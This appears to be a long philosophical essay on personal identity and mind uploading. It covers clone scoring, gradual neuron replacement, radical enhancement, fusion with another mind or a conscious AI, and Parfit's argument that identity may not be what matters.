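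- **Can people tell it apart from a human being?** A convincing fictional character can pass this test without resembling anyone.
- **Is it an individual?** Brunet means a being with something to lose, whose history has consequences that it cannot undo.

Only the question of whether a successor behaves like a particular person is about how a clone relates to its original. A successor could be an individual without resembling anyone who has ever lived.

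To score a clone, Brunet has judges compare it with the original and say which is which. If *a* is the proportion of correct answers, the score is 1 − |2*a* − 1|. A clone scores 1 if the judges are right half the time, which is no better than guessing, and 0.5 if they are right three-quarters of the time. It scores 0 if they are always right, and also if they are always wrong, because they can still tell the two apart even though they mix up the labels. The score depends on the judges and the test, so a clone might fool a stranger for ten minutes but not the original's husband over six months.

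The best evidence Brunet cites about particular people comes from a study by Park and colleagues, who interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and used the interviews to build AI agents. The agents reproduced each person's survey answers about 85% as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. Agents given only demographic information reached about 70%. But answering a questionnaire as someone would is a narrow achievement, and Brunet knows of no study in which people talked to a clone for weeks or months to see when they would notice a difference.

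Brunet suspects that clones would struggle in such a study if they knew their operators could reset them, because a being whose mistakes someone else can erase may never develop the caution and commitment of one that has to live with them. A backup the clone doesn't know about would not change its behavior, and the conjecture would fail if clones could easily fake the signs of having something at stake. Brunet also argues that a good clone need not do what the original does six months later. The person would not have responded in exactly the same way twice, so the clone should give the range of responses the person might have given.

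A perfect score would still show only a close resemblance. Any judge would give Chalmers's twin a perfect score. Two clones built from the same interviews could also both get one, even though they would be separate, since an operator could switch one off while the other kept talking.

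## Does gradual replacement keep the same person?

Engineers could make an artificial brain with your memories by scanning your brain, or by replacing your neurons with chips a few at a time. Many people who think about uploading trust the gradual method more. Chalmers calls it the safest form of uploading and is reasonably confident that it is a form of survival. If both methods could produce the same artificial brain, the reason for trusting the gradual one more has to lie in how the brain was made.

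### One percent a month

Suppose that engineers replace 1% of Dave's brain with a silicon circuit that does the same job. A month later they replace another 1%, and after 100 months no living tissue remains in his brain. Chalmers assumes that the circuits keep Dave conscious throughout, in line with his replacement argument about consciousness. He calls the person after one month Dave₁, the person after two months Dave₂, and so on up to Dave₁₀₀. He then argues:

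1. Each Dave is the same person as the Dave of the month before.
2. If each Dave is the same person as the Dave of the month before, Dave₁₀₀ is Dave.
3. So Dave₁₀₀ is Dave.

Premise 2 follows from the transitivity of identity. Premise 1 is plausible because it is hard to see how changing 1% of a brain could turn its owner into somebody else. If a critic insists that one of the monthly operations kills Dave, the engineers could divide that operation into smaller ones, down to single neurons. The critic would eventually have to say that replacing one neuron can end a person's life. But neurons die all the time, so on that view people might be dying without anybody noticing.

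Replacing 1% of a brain a month would be faster work than it sounds. Wiley and Koene (2016) calculate in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy* that replacing a whole brain in 100 days would require replacing 10,000 neurons every second. By the same arithmetic, Dave's engineers would have to replace about 330 neurons a second, and Merge's about 550.

### Do the small steps add up?

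Like the heap puzzle, Chalmers's argument moves from many small steps to a large conclusion. Conscious Entities' *Downloading Hauskeller* describes the philosopher Michael Hauskeller's example of how this can go wrong. Someone alters a picture of Hauskeller so gradually that nobody notices, until it has become a picture of a different man. We cannot tell when it stopped being a picture of Hauskeller, but that does not prove it still is one.

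The picture's appearance changes, however, and its appearance is what made it a picture of Hauskeller. Dave's circuits are supposed to leave his thoughts, memories and experiences as they were. Only the material changes, and people disagree about whether the material matters.

In *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism*, Weir (2024) argues that he could probably survive having 1% of his brain replaced by a Lego brick, because if losing that much ended a person's existence, fairly common head injuries might be killing people. It doesn't follow that he could survive with a brain that was 90% or 100% Lego. Unlike Lego bricks, Chalmers's circuits do the work of the tissue they replace. But Weir answers that this difference matters only if preserving the brain's functions preserves the person, which is what Chalmers set out to prove.

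Weir is right that surviving the first step of a gradual replacement does not guarantee surviving the last. But a defender of Chalmers can explain, without assuming that function is all that matters, why the Lego series fails to preserve the patient. The patient would lose all experience long before the end, whereas Dave would remain conscious if his circuits can support consciousness.

If the circuits could not support consciousness, however, one month's operation would remove the last tissue that could keep Dave conscious. On a consciousness-based theory, he would not survive that operation, even though it replaced only 1% of his brain, as every other operation did. A small replacement is therefore harmless only if it cannot remove something Dave needs to exist.

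One could also resist the argument by saying that survival comes in degrees. Each Dave would survive to a large degree as the next one but to a smaller degree as later ones, so the original Dave would slowly die over eight years. Chalmers finds this counterintuitive and sees no clear reason to prefer it to the view that Dave exists throughout. The degree view also raises the question of whether the ordinary replacement of matter in our brains is slowly killing us too.

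Alternatively, there might be some months in which it is neither definitely true nor definitely false that the patient is Dave. We accept this about countries. Weir's example is whether England was the same nation after the Norman Conquest of 1066, which partly depends on how much continuity we decide to require. It is much harder to accept about ourselves. If surgeons were about to replace half your brain with powerful silicon circuits, you would want to know whether you or someone else would wake up, and it would seem that one or the other must be true.

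In *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading*, Clas Weber thinks survival seems all-or-nothing because we imagine it from the inside, where we cannot picture a borderline case of having an experience. He argues that there could still be cases where it is indeterminate whether a person survives. Most things in nature have vague boundaries, and it would be surprising if people were an exception.

Even if Weber is right, this only weakens the argument that Dave₁₀₀ is Dave and doesn't show that he is someone else. Everybody agrees that the single grain left at the end is not a heap, and the puzzle is where the change took place. Wiley and Koene point out that when we compare uploading procedures, we don't know whether there is any such change. The same is true of Dave and Dave₁₀₀.

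### One unbroken stream

To make the best case for gradual replacement, Chalmers supposes that Dave is awake while the engineers replace his neurons one at a time over several hours. He then argues in four steps:

1. Replacing one neuron or a small group does not interrupt consciousness, so Dave's consciousness is continuous from each moment to the next.
2. If it is continuous from each moment to the next, it is continuous throughout the procedure.
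3. If it is continuous throughout, there is a single stream of consciousness from beginning to end.
4. If there is a single stream, the original person survives.

This version gives a positive reason to think that Dave survives, rather than relying only on how small each change is. It also fits Dainton and Bayne's Inseparability Thesis, the claim that all the experiences in one non-branching stream belong to one person.

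But the argument assumes that a machine can be conscious. Dave's stream of consciousness can last until the end only if the new parts can take over producing his experience. If only living tissue can do that, the stream stops somewhere along the way, and the argument fails however slowly and carefully the parts are replaced. Wang observes that the debate about identity and uploading tends to assume that the upload is conscious. Wang also observes that if Dave lost consciousness during the replacement, the result could not count as his continuation.

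Even if the premise is true, it may not be enough to show that Dave survives. Weir reports an objection by Joseph Corabi and Susan Schneider, who argue that "continuous" is ambiguous. If a continuous stream is by definition one that preserves the person, conscious chips do not guarantee a continuous stream. Experience might occur at every moment but belong to Dave at the beginning and to a new artificial being at the end. If "continuous" means something weaker, the stream could be continuous without Dave surviving.

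Dainton defines a stream of consciousness as a chain of overlapping experiences. This definition does not mention persons, so it leaves open whether one stream always belongs to one person. Labukt's case of the chocolate gives some reason to think it does.

This answer leaves a gap in the first step of Chalmers's argument. His replacement argument supports the claim that Dave keeps having the same *kind* of experience, but it does not directly show that each experience flows into the next when a chip replaces a neuron. Dave's saying that it does would not settle this, since a conscious copy would say the same.

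Chalmers also predicts that if gradual uploading becomes common, most people will come to regard it as survival. Their friends will say that everything seems the same, and the belief that the procedure kills them will come to seem "faintly ridiculous." Corabi and Schneider reply that your friends would react the same way to a replica they could not tell from you. Chalmers may well be right about what people would believe, but their belief would be poor evidence of survival.

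### Ten seconds, asleep or awake

Even if every new part can support consciousness, the speed of replacement might still matter. Labukt, who used cases about tonsil operations to test whether people survive a temporary loss of the capacity for consciousness, examines this with three further cases. In each, aliens destroy all the neurons that produce your consciousness and replace them with perfect copies. The copies are living neurons, so nobody can object that they are made of the wrong material.

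In one case, the aliens replace your neurons with copies one at a time over ten seconds while you are under anesthesia. Hours later, someone wakes up. In another, you are also under anesthesia, but the aliens remove and destroy all your neurons at once and install the copies ten seconds later. In the last case, you are awake with your eyes closed, enjoying a piece of chocolate. The aliens replace your neurons one at a time over ten seconds, and the taste never changes.

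| Case | Are you conscious during the replacement? | Do old and new neurons work side by side? | Dainton and Duncan | McMahan | Labukt's reaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual, under anesthesia | No | Yes | You survive | You do not survive | Worrying, and too much like removing all the neurons together |
| All together, under anesthesia | No | No | You do not survive | You do not survive | You do not survive, if consciousness-based theories are right |
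| Gradual, while tasting chocolate | Yes | Yes | You survive | You do not survive | You seem to go on with the experience |

Neither Dainton nor Duncan limits how fast the brain can be replaced, because both compare it only with what it was a moment before. Dainton looks for experiences that would flow together and Duncan looks for shared parts, and replacing one neuron at a time preserves both. McMahan is stricter and accepts a complete replacement only if it takes much longer than ten seconds.

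Labukt finds McMahan's view more convincing when you are unconscious during the replacement. It is hard to believe that you survive only if each new neuron spends a few moments connected to old ones. The possibility of an experience running through those ten seconds seems too little for your survival to depend on. But in the chocolate case, a limit on the speed of replacement seems irrelevant. Something like this could be happening to you as you read, and it is hard to believe that you would therefore be gone in a few seconds.

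If both reactions are right, fast replacement is safe only while you are awake, so falling asleep halfway through would kill you. Labukt finds this deeply implausible. Dainton and McMahan each avoid this result by treating conscious and unconscious replacement alike, so each has to reject one of the reactions. Labukt adds that if some of our reactions to such cases have to be wrong, the others give weaker support to consciousness-based theories.

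The disagreement matters less for slow procedures. Your brain ordinarily replaces most of its matter within months. If you survive that, the speed of Dave's 100-month replacement is no reason to think he dies, though the change of material might be. And if anesthesia alone makes no difference to survival, staying awake doesn't improve a customer's chance of surviving, even if it feels reassuring.

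### Is gradual replacement just slow copying?

Chalmers sees no difference in principle between replacing a brain over years and doing it over hours. The same seems true of hours and minutes, and of minutes and seconds. If the engineers keep speeding up, they eventually replace the whole brain at once. He turns this into an argument that if Dave survives gradual uploading, he would also survive instant uploading. Its conclusion is the opposite of his DigiDave argument's, so at least one of the two arguments must be unsound.

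Chalmers thinks the best way to resist the speeding-up argument is to say that the intermediate stages carry a person's identity from the old brain to the new one. Many people think about the ship of Theseus this way. Its owners replace its planks one by one over the years, and the result seems to be the same ship, while a duplicate built from scratch would arguably be a new one. But Chalmers doubts that we can learn much about people from ships. Whether to call something the same ship may be only a question of words, but whether you will survive seems to be more than that.

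Corabi and Schneider also see no important difference between instant and gradual uploading, but they are pessimistic about both. They think a person could not survive an instant upload, partly because she would have to jump from one place to another, like Jake in *Mindscan*. They think gradual uploading raises the same problems.

Wiley and Koene agree that a person survives either both methods or neither, although they think people survive both. In their version of scan-and-copy, technicians use the scan to build an artificial brain rather than to run a simulation on an ordinary computer. This brain is identical, down to the last atom, to the one that gradual replacement would have produced. They connect the two methods through an imaginary procedure called instantaneous replacement, which resembles nanotransfer except that all the devices take over at once when someone flips a master switch.

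Scan-and-copy differs from instantaneous replacement mainly in distance, because the new brain may be across the room. But even a device inside the skull cannot be in exactly the same place as the neuron it replaces. The neuron's function moves perhaps 10 to 100 microns, and over billions of neurons these moves add up to hundreds or thousands of kilometers. If any such move is fatal, in-place replacement is fatal too. If only long moves are fatal, there must be a distance at which survival suddenly fails, or a range in which the new brain is, for example, 80% the original person and 20% someone new. Wiley and Koene find both ideas absurd, since the brain would be physically the same wherever the technicians built it.

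They apply the same argument to speed to connect instantaneous replacement with slow replacement. Replacing the brain in a day would already mean replacing a million neurons every second. They see no reason why Dave should survive at that rate and die at a slightly higher one, when the finished brains would be identical. They add that people's intuitions favor distances too small for us to notice, and that much larger or smaller aliens might draw the line elsewhere. Since no examination of the finished brain could reveal a difference in identity, they think the simpler theory is that there isn't one.

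This places too much weight on the finished brain. As the case of the exact twin showed, two people can have identical brains, so examining someone's brain cannot always reveal who he is. Weber adds that a future person with no causal connection to you could not be you. Scans do provide a causal connection, but whether it is the right kind depends on the new brain's history, not its final state.

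### Selective optimism

Weber defends what he calls selective optimism, the view that a person could survive gradual replacement but not scan-and-copy. He argues mainly against the claim that speed makes no difference. A tree that loses its leaves and grows new ones is still the same tree, and a car that comes back from the garage with a few new parts is still your car. But if someone replaced every cell of the tree in an instant, or the mechanics threw away all the car's parts and built the same model from new ones, you would have a new tree or a new car.

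Speed matters, in Weber's view, because it affects how far a thing causes its own future. A rock is round today largely because it was round yesterday. Philosophers call this immanent causation, in contrast to cases where one thing acts on another. Suppose that one of Michelangelo's statues crumbled and we later put all its matter back exactly as it was. Weber thinks we would have made a replica, because the earlier statue would not have caused the later one in the right way. (Labukt had the opposite reaction to a brain that a machine rebuilt from its own particles.)

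Weber illustrates the effect of speed with an object that has 100 equally important parts. He assumes that a new part takes three units of time to settle in and become one of the object's old parts. The level of immanent causation is the share of old parts among those that cause the object's next state. After ten units of time, the results are:

| Parts replaced per unit of time | Replaced so far | New parts not yet settled in | Level of immanent causation |
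|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 3 | 0.97 |
| 5 | 50 | 15 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 100 | 30 | 0.70 |
| All 100 in one instant | 100 | 100, immediately afterward | 0, immediately afterward |

When engineers replace a brain slowly, the chips have time to become part of it. Weber concludes that the same brain exists throughout and changes from organic to artificial. In instant replacement and scan-and-copy, engineers destroy one brain and make another.

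Whether this matters to Dave depends on what a person is. Some psychological theorists require a person's mental life to continue in the same brain, so on their view he survives only the gradual procedure. Others accept any reliable cause of mental continuity, including a scan, so they have no reason to favor the gradual procedure. Animalists could also reach Weber's conclusion, since the destructive scan kills the organism and gradual replacement need not.

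Weber also assumes that silicon neurons can support a continuous mental life, which he acknowledges biological theorists of consciousness deny. If those theorists are right, the artificial brain might still be Dave's brain, just as his heart would still be his if it stopped beating. But Dave would not have survived, according to theories that require his mental life to continue in that brain.

The toy model also leaves out how long a real chip would take to settle in. If *s* is the settling time and *t* is the time needed to replace everything, the level is 1 − *s*/*t* once replacement has gone on for longer than *s*. If a chip settles in within a second of starting work, even a ten-second replacement reaches 0.9. If settling in takes six months, Merge's five-year replacement also reaches 0.9, but a replacement over six months or less would end with no chips settled in. Weber suggests that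 a chip becomes an old part by taking an active role in the brain's work, but gives no figure for how long this takes. A skeptic could add that calling a chip one of the *original* brain's old parts assumes that the original brain survived the chip's installation.

Weber accepts that his view must allow either a sharp cutoff or borderline cases. He thinks it most plausible that people fully survive above some imprecise threshold of immanent causation, with borderline cases below it. This is inelegant, but we already need a similar view of trees and cars. Wiley and Koene claim that a theory that ignores the speed of replacement is simpler. Weber replies that this is true only if we also ignore speed for ordinary objects, and that otherwise they have to explain why people are an exception.

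Selective optimism also helps with the problem of duplicates, which *The multiplicity objection against uploading optimism* (2025) discusses as an influential argument against uploading. Wiley and Koene point out that this problem can arise even for gradual replacement, which seems safe because there is never more than one brain. Engineers could carry out an in-place procedure that produced a duplicate and left the living brain unharmed. A selective optimist can answer that the unharmed brain would still be causing its own future, so Dave would stay with it.

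Wang thinks that gradual replacement slowly produces another being, and that fully equivalent silicon neurons are conceivable but impossible under the actual laws of nature. Weber thinks a chip can become part of the brain by working in it, but Wang thinks the engineers gradually take over from the self-regulating system that would have to absorb the chip.

*Asymmetrical replacement and the limits of functionalism* (2026) considers the reverse procedure, in which living neurons gradually replace the parts of a silicon system. It argues that preserving functional organization does not guarantee what optimists about gradual uploading expect.

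Suppose that in the reversed case the silicon system feels nothing and the finished living brain is conscious. If the steps in Dave's case are too small to change who he is, these steps should be too small as well, so the unfeeling machine and the conscious brain should be the same individual. A consciousness-based theorist cannot accept that, because on this view nobody was there at the start and someone came into existence partway through, although no single step replaced more than 1% of the system. Chalmers can avoid this result by holding that the silicon system was conscious from the beginning.

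## Could you be changed too much, or merged with another mind?

Dave's silicon circuits do exactly what his neurons did, so his memories, tastes and intelligence stay the same. Merge's customers, by contrast, are paying to become different. Even if every chip supports consciousness and the surgeons work slowly enough to satisfy Weber, a woman who finishes the program may think in ways she could not have followed five years earlier. And if the system she joins is an AI with experiences of its own, the procedure may turn two conscious beings into one.

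### Too many changes

Schneider's warning in Nautilus applies even to chips that keep their owners conscious: "After too many changes, the person who remains may not even be you." Turner and Schneider warn that you might not survive a radical enough enhancement, even one that replaces no brain tissue, depending on which of your properties are essential. If your character or way of reasoning is one of them, you could keep every neuron and still cease to exist.

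Chalmers is more hopeful about enhancements that would give people a wholly different cognitive architecture (the basic organization of abilities such as memory and reasoning). He thinks that if engineers overhauled his mind one component at a time, and each stage had reasonable psychological continuity with the one before, it would be reasonable to hold that he had survived.

But a mind can change a great deal without breaking psychological continuity, which requires only a chain of overlapping connections. In *Personal Identity*, Parfit (1971) suggests that direct connections, which he calls connectedness, matter more to survival than continuity does, and he stresses that they come in degrees.

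Suppose 90% of a woman's direct connections last from one year to the next, and old connections fade at the same rate as new ones. After two years, 81% of the original connections remain (0.9 × 0.9). After ten years, about 35% remain (0.9¹⁰), and after 20 years, about 12%. The chain is still unbroken, because each year she is strongly connected with the woman of the year before.

Merge could produce a much larger change in less time. If its enhancements preserved 95% of a customer's connections each month, less than 5% would remain after five years (0.95⁶⁰), even though each month's change would easily pass Chalmers's test. But an implant could also slow the loss. If it raised the share of connections the first woman keeps each year from 90% to 99%, she would still have about 90% of her original connections after ten years.

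If we trust our ordinary judgments about childhood, people can survive losing most of their connections. You probably have very few direct connections with yourself at the age of three, but most people would say that you were that child. Anyone who thinks that a customer who keeps only 5% of her connections has died must explain why the child survived. The speed of the change might make the difference, but then unbroken continuity is not enough for survival, and we need to know how quickly someone can change and still survive.

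Parfit thinks we expect too much of the word "I." He imagines people whose bodies last forever while their memories fade and their characters slowly change. Each of them is psychologically continuous with someone in the distant past but has no direct psychological connection with that person. Parfit suggests that they should say, "It was not I who did that, but an earlier self." He recommends that we talk this way too, and thinks that where we draw the line between selves is a matter of choice. Parfit (1973) writes that identity is all-or-nothing only in its logic, and that "in its nature it has degrees."

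This may not reassure a customer who is afraid of the operation. If the enhanced being is going to be in pain, choosing whether to call that being herself won't determine whether she feels the pain. Parfit would answer that once she knows how she and the enhanced being are related, there is nothing further to find out, but consciousness-based theorists disagree.

### Whose life story?

On consciousness-based theories, a person survives any amount of psychological change as long as her stream of consciousness, or her capacity for it, continues. She would survive even if an enhancement replaced her whole character in an afternoon. Gottlieb would add that she might no longer be the same *responsible* person, answerable for her earlier promises, because that also requires psychological continuity. A sudden change could break that continuity, but Chalmers's gradual overhaul would not.

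Narrative views require an unbroken chain and also that you understand your life as a connected story. Turner and Schneider name Marya Schechtman and Anthony Rudd among the most prominent defenders of these views. Rudd compares this story to the immaterial self that Descartes believed in, since it gives a person the same sense of unity without being an immaterial thing. Schechtman argues that our experience essentially takes place over time, and that no moment or series of moments can capture it. If she is right, comparing each stage of an overhaul with the stage before, as Chalmers does, could miss a break that shows up only in the life as a whole.

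Imagine two people who each keep 35% of their psychological connections over ten years. One left the law for music, lost her faith and moved abroad, and she can explain how each change led to the next. The other had his tastes and convictions altered by monthly software updates, and he has no idea why he wants what he now wants. On a narrative view, she has survived but he may not have, even though both changed by the same amount.

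Narrative views can explain why these two cases seem so different, but a person can have a convincing story that is false. The split-brain patient did when explaining the shovel by mentioning a chicken shed, and an enhanced customer might be much better at inventing such stories. Turner and Schneider think engineers may be able to design a chip that preserves narrative structure. But a chip could also generate a satisfying explanation for changes it had caused itself, which would hardly protect its owner. Narrative views also have trouble with newborns. If you could not exist without a life story, you were never a newborn, because newborns don't have one.

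Coseru objects to theories that treat identity and change as incompatible, and prefers to see living organisms as processes, not things. A process lasts by changing, so a large change presumably wouldn't be dangerous in itself. But living processes generate, organize and regulate themselves, and Coseru finds it hard to imagine how systems that depend on assembly lines, maintenance and power grids could do the same. If he is right, becoming much smarter threatens Merge's customers less than coming to depend on machinery that others have to keep running.

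### Two people wake up as one

Fusion is the reverse of fission. Parfit imagines two people whose bodies grow into one while both are unconscious. One person then wakes up and seems to remember both lives. Parfit calls these apparent memories quasi-memories, or "q-memories." You q-remember an experience if you seem to remember it, somebody had it, and your apparent memory depends on it in the way that memories normally do. Ordinary memories are q-memories of your own experiences.

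Desires are harder to combine because some of them conflict. If you like Palladio's architecture and plan to visit Venice, and the other person likes Giotto's paintings and plans to visit Padua, the merged person can have both tastes and make both trips. But if you hate red hair and always vote Labour, and the other person loves red hair and always votes Conservative, the merged person will be indifferent to red hair and have no settled party.

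If you merge with another person, then strictly speaking at least one of you does not survive. Identity is transitive, so the person who wakes up cannot be numerically identical to both of you. If you both contributed equally, there is no reason to pick one over the other, so it seems that neither of you survives.

Parfit nevertheless argues that fusion is "not clearly failure to survive." Many people welcome treatments that change some of their traits and desires, and he thinks only the very self-satisfied would regard this as death. He also compares choosing a fusion partner to choosing a husband or wife, and suggests that people could make sure they were compatible, perhaps by trying out a fusion first.

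These comparisons work best if your partner is a lot like you. A conscious AI might bring far more memories and stronger desires than another person would. Parfit suggests that when two desires conflict, they could cancel out if they are equally strong, and if they aren't, the stronger one could become weaker. Suppose your wish to stay near your family has a strength of 2 and the AI's wish to leave has a strength of 10. By simple subtraction, the merged being would want to leave with a strength of 8.

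Memories need not cancel out, so all of yours could last. But if the AI had a thousand lifetimes' worth of memories, only about one in a thousand of the merged being's memories would come from you. Whether you are strongly connected with that being therefore depends on whether we count the share of your memories that it keeps or the share of its memories that came from you.

A closest-continuer theorist might say that the merged being is whoever contributed more to it. Your survival would then depend on what the other mind contributed. Even if you contributed the same memories and desires in both cases, you could survive a merger with a simple AI but not with a larger one.

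In *Coalescing Minds*, Sotala and Valpola (2012) imagine Albert and Bob merging into Albob. Some psychological theories imply that Albob is both men, and others that he is a new person whose two predecessors no longer exist. Either way, Albob may feel like both, since he remembers doing what each of them did. Sotala and Valpola also ask whether forcing someone into such a merger would be equivalent to murder.

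### A threshold between two minds and one

On consciousness-based theories, you cannot fuse with an AI that isn't conscious, because there is no second subject. You can only acquire its information and goals, which might change you radically. If the AI is conscious, two streams of consciousness may merge into one. Dainton and Bayne's Inseparability Thesis does not determine whose stream results, because it covers only streams that do not branch.

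Nobody has come close to joining two minds. *Mine or Yours?* (2026) reports that links between human brains have so far carried only simple, mostly binary signals, and deeper connections are still proposals. Sotala and Valpola estimate that joining two brains would take at least millions of connections. The corpus callosum, which joins the two halves of a brain, has 200 to 250 million fibers.

Integrated information theory makes a definite prediction about what would happen as engineers added connections between two brains. According to the theory, when systems overlap, only the one with the most integrated information (Φ) is conscious. Two people in conversation form a loosely integrated system, but each brain has a much higher Φ than the pair, so there are two minds and no third one. Suppose each brain has a Φ of 10, in made-up units. If the added connections raise the pair's Φ to 9.9,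 there are still two minds. When it reaches 10.1, the pair becomes the conscious system, and neither brain has a mind of its own.

The neuroscientist Christof Koch, a leading defender of the theory, described this process in a debate with the neurosurgeon Michael Egnor, transcribed by Mind Matters (2025). At first, Koch would remain himself but see what Egnor saw, as if through a virtual-reality headset. Beyond a certain number of fibers, both men would abruptly disappear, and a single mind with four hemispheres and two mouths would replace them. In his book *The Feeling of Life Itself*, quoted by GeekWire, Koch writes that "our death coincides with the birth of a new amalgamated über-mind."

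The theory determines how many minds there are at a given moment, but it doesn't by itself show that both men have died. According to the theory, the set of neurons that supports your consciousness can change from moment to moment, and nobody thinks you die whenever a neuron joins it. One could argue that a second brain is just a much larger addition. Koch's conclusion is more convincing if the two brains are equal partners, because Egnor would then have as good a claim as Koch to be the new mind.

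The conclusion is harder to accept if the connection is later broken. Sotala and Valpola think two minds similar to the original ones might then return. Suppose the two men were joined for an hour and then separated. The man who got up with Koch's brain, body and memories would surely be Koch. So either Koch existed during that hour, or a person can stop existing and come back. Duncan's theory, as he states it, does not allow a person to come back.

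*Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere (TAME)* describes every brain as a fusion of neural modules that gives rise to a single self. This makes merged minds seem less strange, but we can't infer from it what would happen to you in a merger, because your brain's modules were presumably never separate people.

Koch does not expect a brain linked to an ordinary computer to fuse with it, because under his theory such machines have no unified consciousness. He told GeekWire that the link would be like having a search engine in your head. He leaves open whether machines wired more like brains would be different.

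### Krista and Tatiana Hogan

Egnor replied to Koch that this experiment had already happened in nature. Krista and Tatiana Hogan, born in 2006, are twins joined at the head, and a thin band of tissue connects their thalami. *A Case of Shared Consciousness* (Cochrane, 2020) collects the evidence from newspapers and television documentaries because researchers had not published a thorough study of the twins.

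Tatiana can report what Krista's eyes see when her own are covered. Krista tastes what Tatiana eats, and tries to stop her from eating ketchup. Tatiana can move Krista's right arm, and Krista can move Tatiana's left leg. When one is hurt, both cry. But after a sledding accident, Krista said she had felt Tatiana's injury and it hadn't hurt her. The twins say they talk to each other in their heads. Cochrane suggests testing this by having them silently agree on a number between one and a thousand and then say it at the same moment. But the twins have different preferences, they sometimes fight, and one can sleep while the other is awake.

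Cochrane considers three explanations:

- **One consciousness.** Krista and Tatiana are two personalities within a single stream. Cochrane cannot rule this out but thinks it unlikely, especially if each twin feels in control of movements that the other cannot make.
- **Two that overlap.** Some experiences, such as a particular headache, belong to both girls, while others belong to only one.
- **Two that are separate.** Information crosses the bridge, and each girl has her own experience of it.

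If the twins have two streams, nothing they say or do could show whether the streams overlap, since both girls would describe the same headache either way. Current brain scans could not settle this either. Cochrane therefore argues from a general principle. He thinks each part of an experience is located where the brain processes it, because neuroscientists have found no single place where the brain assembles finished experiences. The brain processes pain partly in the thalamus and partly before the signals get there. When something hurts Krista's arm, this processing happens once, in Krista's brain, before anything reaches Tatiana. Cochrane concludes that part of the pain is a single experience that both girls have.

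On some theories, however, pain becomes conscious only through wider interactions in the brain, and most of these are separate in the twins. Cochrane replies that the process making a pain conscious may be spread out even if the pain itself is in one place. But someone who thinks the experience *is* the wider pattern of activity has no reason to accept this. Integrated information theorists cannot accept it either, because their theory does not allow two overlapping systems to be conscious at once.

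The twins are good evidence that two subjects can remain distinct even when many signals pass between their brains. They do not refute Koch, whose theory predicts that minds fuse only above a threshold, which the thin bridge between the twins' brains may not reach. Nobody knows where that threshold lies, and the size of a connection may be a poor guide to whether minds will fuse, since UCSB's *New findings in split-brain science* reports that even minimal fiber connections can unify consciousness. The twins' brains were also connected as they developed, so their case cannot show what would happen if two adults with separate pasts were connected.

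### Joining a conscious AI

Two minds might lose track of whose thoughts were whose long before they fused. The philosopher William Hirstein proposed connecting the areas in the back of one person's brain that represent things to the areas in the front of another's that control thought and action. He expected the receiver to have the other person's experiences but recognize that they were not her own.

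*Mine or Yours?* tried something similar with two language models. When one model's priority reached the other in a signed text message, the receiver correctly attributed it to its partner. When the priority came through a direct link that weighted both models' memories equally, the receiver described it as its own original assignment in about half of its answers.

This suggests that a Merge customer could sincerely describe the AI's goals as her own even if she and the AI were still two separate subjects. But it is not evidence about experience, and human brains may keep better track of where their thoughts come from. Parfit expected people who could q-remember other lives to be cautious, and to think that someone, probably themselves, had done what they seemed to remember. He assumed they would know that they could have other people's memories.

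If a customer joins an AI that is already conscious, there are four main possibilities:

| Outcome | What happens | Do you survive? |
|---|---|---|
| You absorb the AI | Your consciousness continues and gains the AI's memories and skills, while the AI's own consciousness ends | Yes, on consciousness-based theories, however much you change |
| The AI absorbs you | The AI's consciousness continues and gains your memories and control of your body, while yours ends | No, on consciousness-based theories; yes, for an animalist, if your body stays alive |
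| A new subject replaces both | One consciousness begins and the two earlier ones end | No, according to Koch; for Parfit, there may be no clear answer |
| Two subjects share one brain | Both consciousnesses continue side by side, perhaps with some experiences in common | Yes, though you may have to share control of your body |

If only one subject remained, it would be hard to tell which of the first three outcomes had occurred. In each case, a single being would remember both the customer's childhood and the AI's training, and would call itself "I." It could not work out from its memories whether it used to be the customer, the AI or neither.

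The history of the merged being's parts would be more informative, at least on Duncan's theory. If the tissue that produced the customer's consciousness before the merger still produces the merged being's consciousness, and the AI's circuits have only added to it, the customer has absorbed the AI. If the AI's circuits produce most of that consciousness, and her tissue could drop out without interrupting it, the AI has a better claim to be the merged being.

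A customer could avoid the problem by choosing parts that had never been conscious on their own. Sotala and Valpola describe an "exocortex", an artificial extension of the cortex that would probably need months or years to learn to work with the brain. If it had no experiences before surgeons connected it, there would be no second conscious subject for her to fuse with.

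## Does it matter whether the successor is you?

Derek Parfit thought a future being could give you everything worth wanting in survival without being you. If he was right, a customer who asks whether she would survive Merge is wrong to assume that survival is what she should care about, and a conscious successor who is somebody else may still be worth having.

### Fred and his two survivors

Parfit's argument relies on fission, in which surgeons put the two hemispheres of a brain into different bodies. *Personal Identity Review* (2010), a post on a philosophy blog, calls the original person Fred and the two resulting people Lefty and Righty. If the surgeons moved only the left hemisphere, Fred would seem to survive as Lefty. If they move both, he is identical to neither Lefty nor Righty.

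Parfit points out that Lefty has the same hemisphere, memories and plans in both operations. Fred was content to wake up as Lefty alone, so it would be odd for him to regard the double operation as death when the only difference is that Righty wakes up too. Yet after the double operation nobody is identical to Fred, so he must have cared about something other than identity.

Fear seems to support Parfit too. Suppose Fred learns that both patients will wake up in agony. If only identity mattered, he would have no selfish reason to mind, because neither patient would be him, but almost anyone in his position would be terrified. A defender of identity can answer that Fred will be one of the two, though nobody can tell which. But it is hard to say what would make that patient Fred, since the other is connected to him equally well.

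According to the post, there is no such hidden fact. Suppose Jim starts a club with the same name and rules as one he founded in his youth, but with new members. Once we know this, we have nothing left to discover about whether it is "really" the same club, and we only have to decide whether to call it that. Reductionists such as Parfit think the same is true of people once we know how the earlier and later person are connected.

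Even if Parfit's argument succeeds, it does not show that an artificial successor would be good enough, because Lefty and Righty each have half of Fred's living brain. Someone could agree that identity is unimportant and still care whether her own brain tissue survives, and an upload contains none of it. The post's author cares more about memories, values and projects, whatever their physical form, but admits to having no real argument against a reductionist who cares about a particular brain.

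### If there is no self to lose

The no-self view is more radical. In Turner and Schneider's summary, David Hume held that there are bundles of impressions with no self underneath, and the Buddha taught that nobody survives because there is no person to survive. On this view, a conscious successor's happiness matters as much as yours would have.

But the view gives you no special reason to want a successor who resembles you. If her happiness matters only because it is happiness, a stranger's matters just as much, and the money spent on Merge might do more good elsewhere. *Personal Identity Review* notes that Parfit sometimes similarly concluded that reductionism should make us less concerned with ourselves and more impartial.

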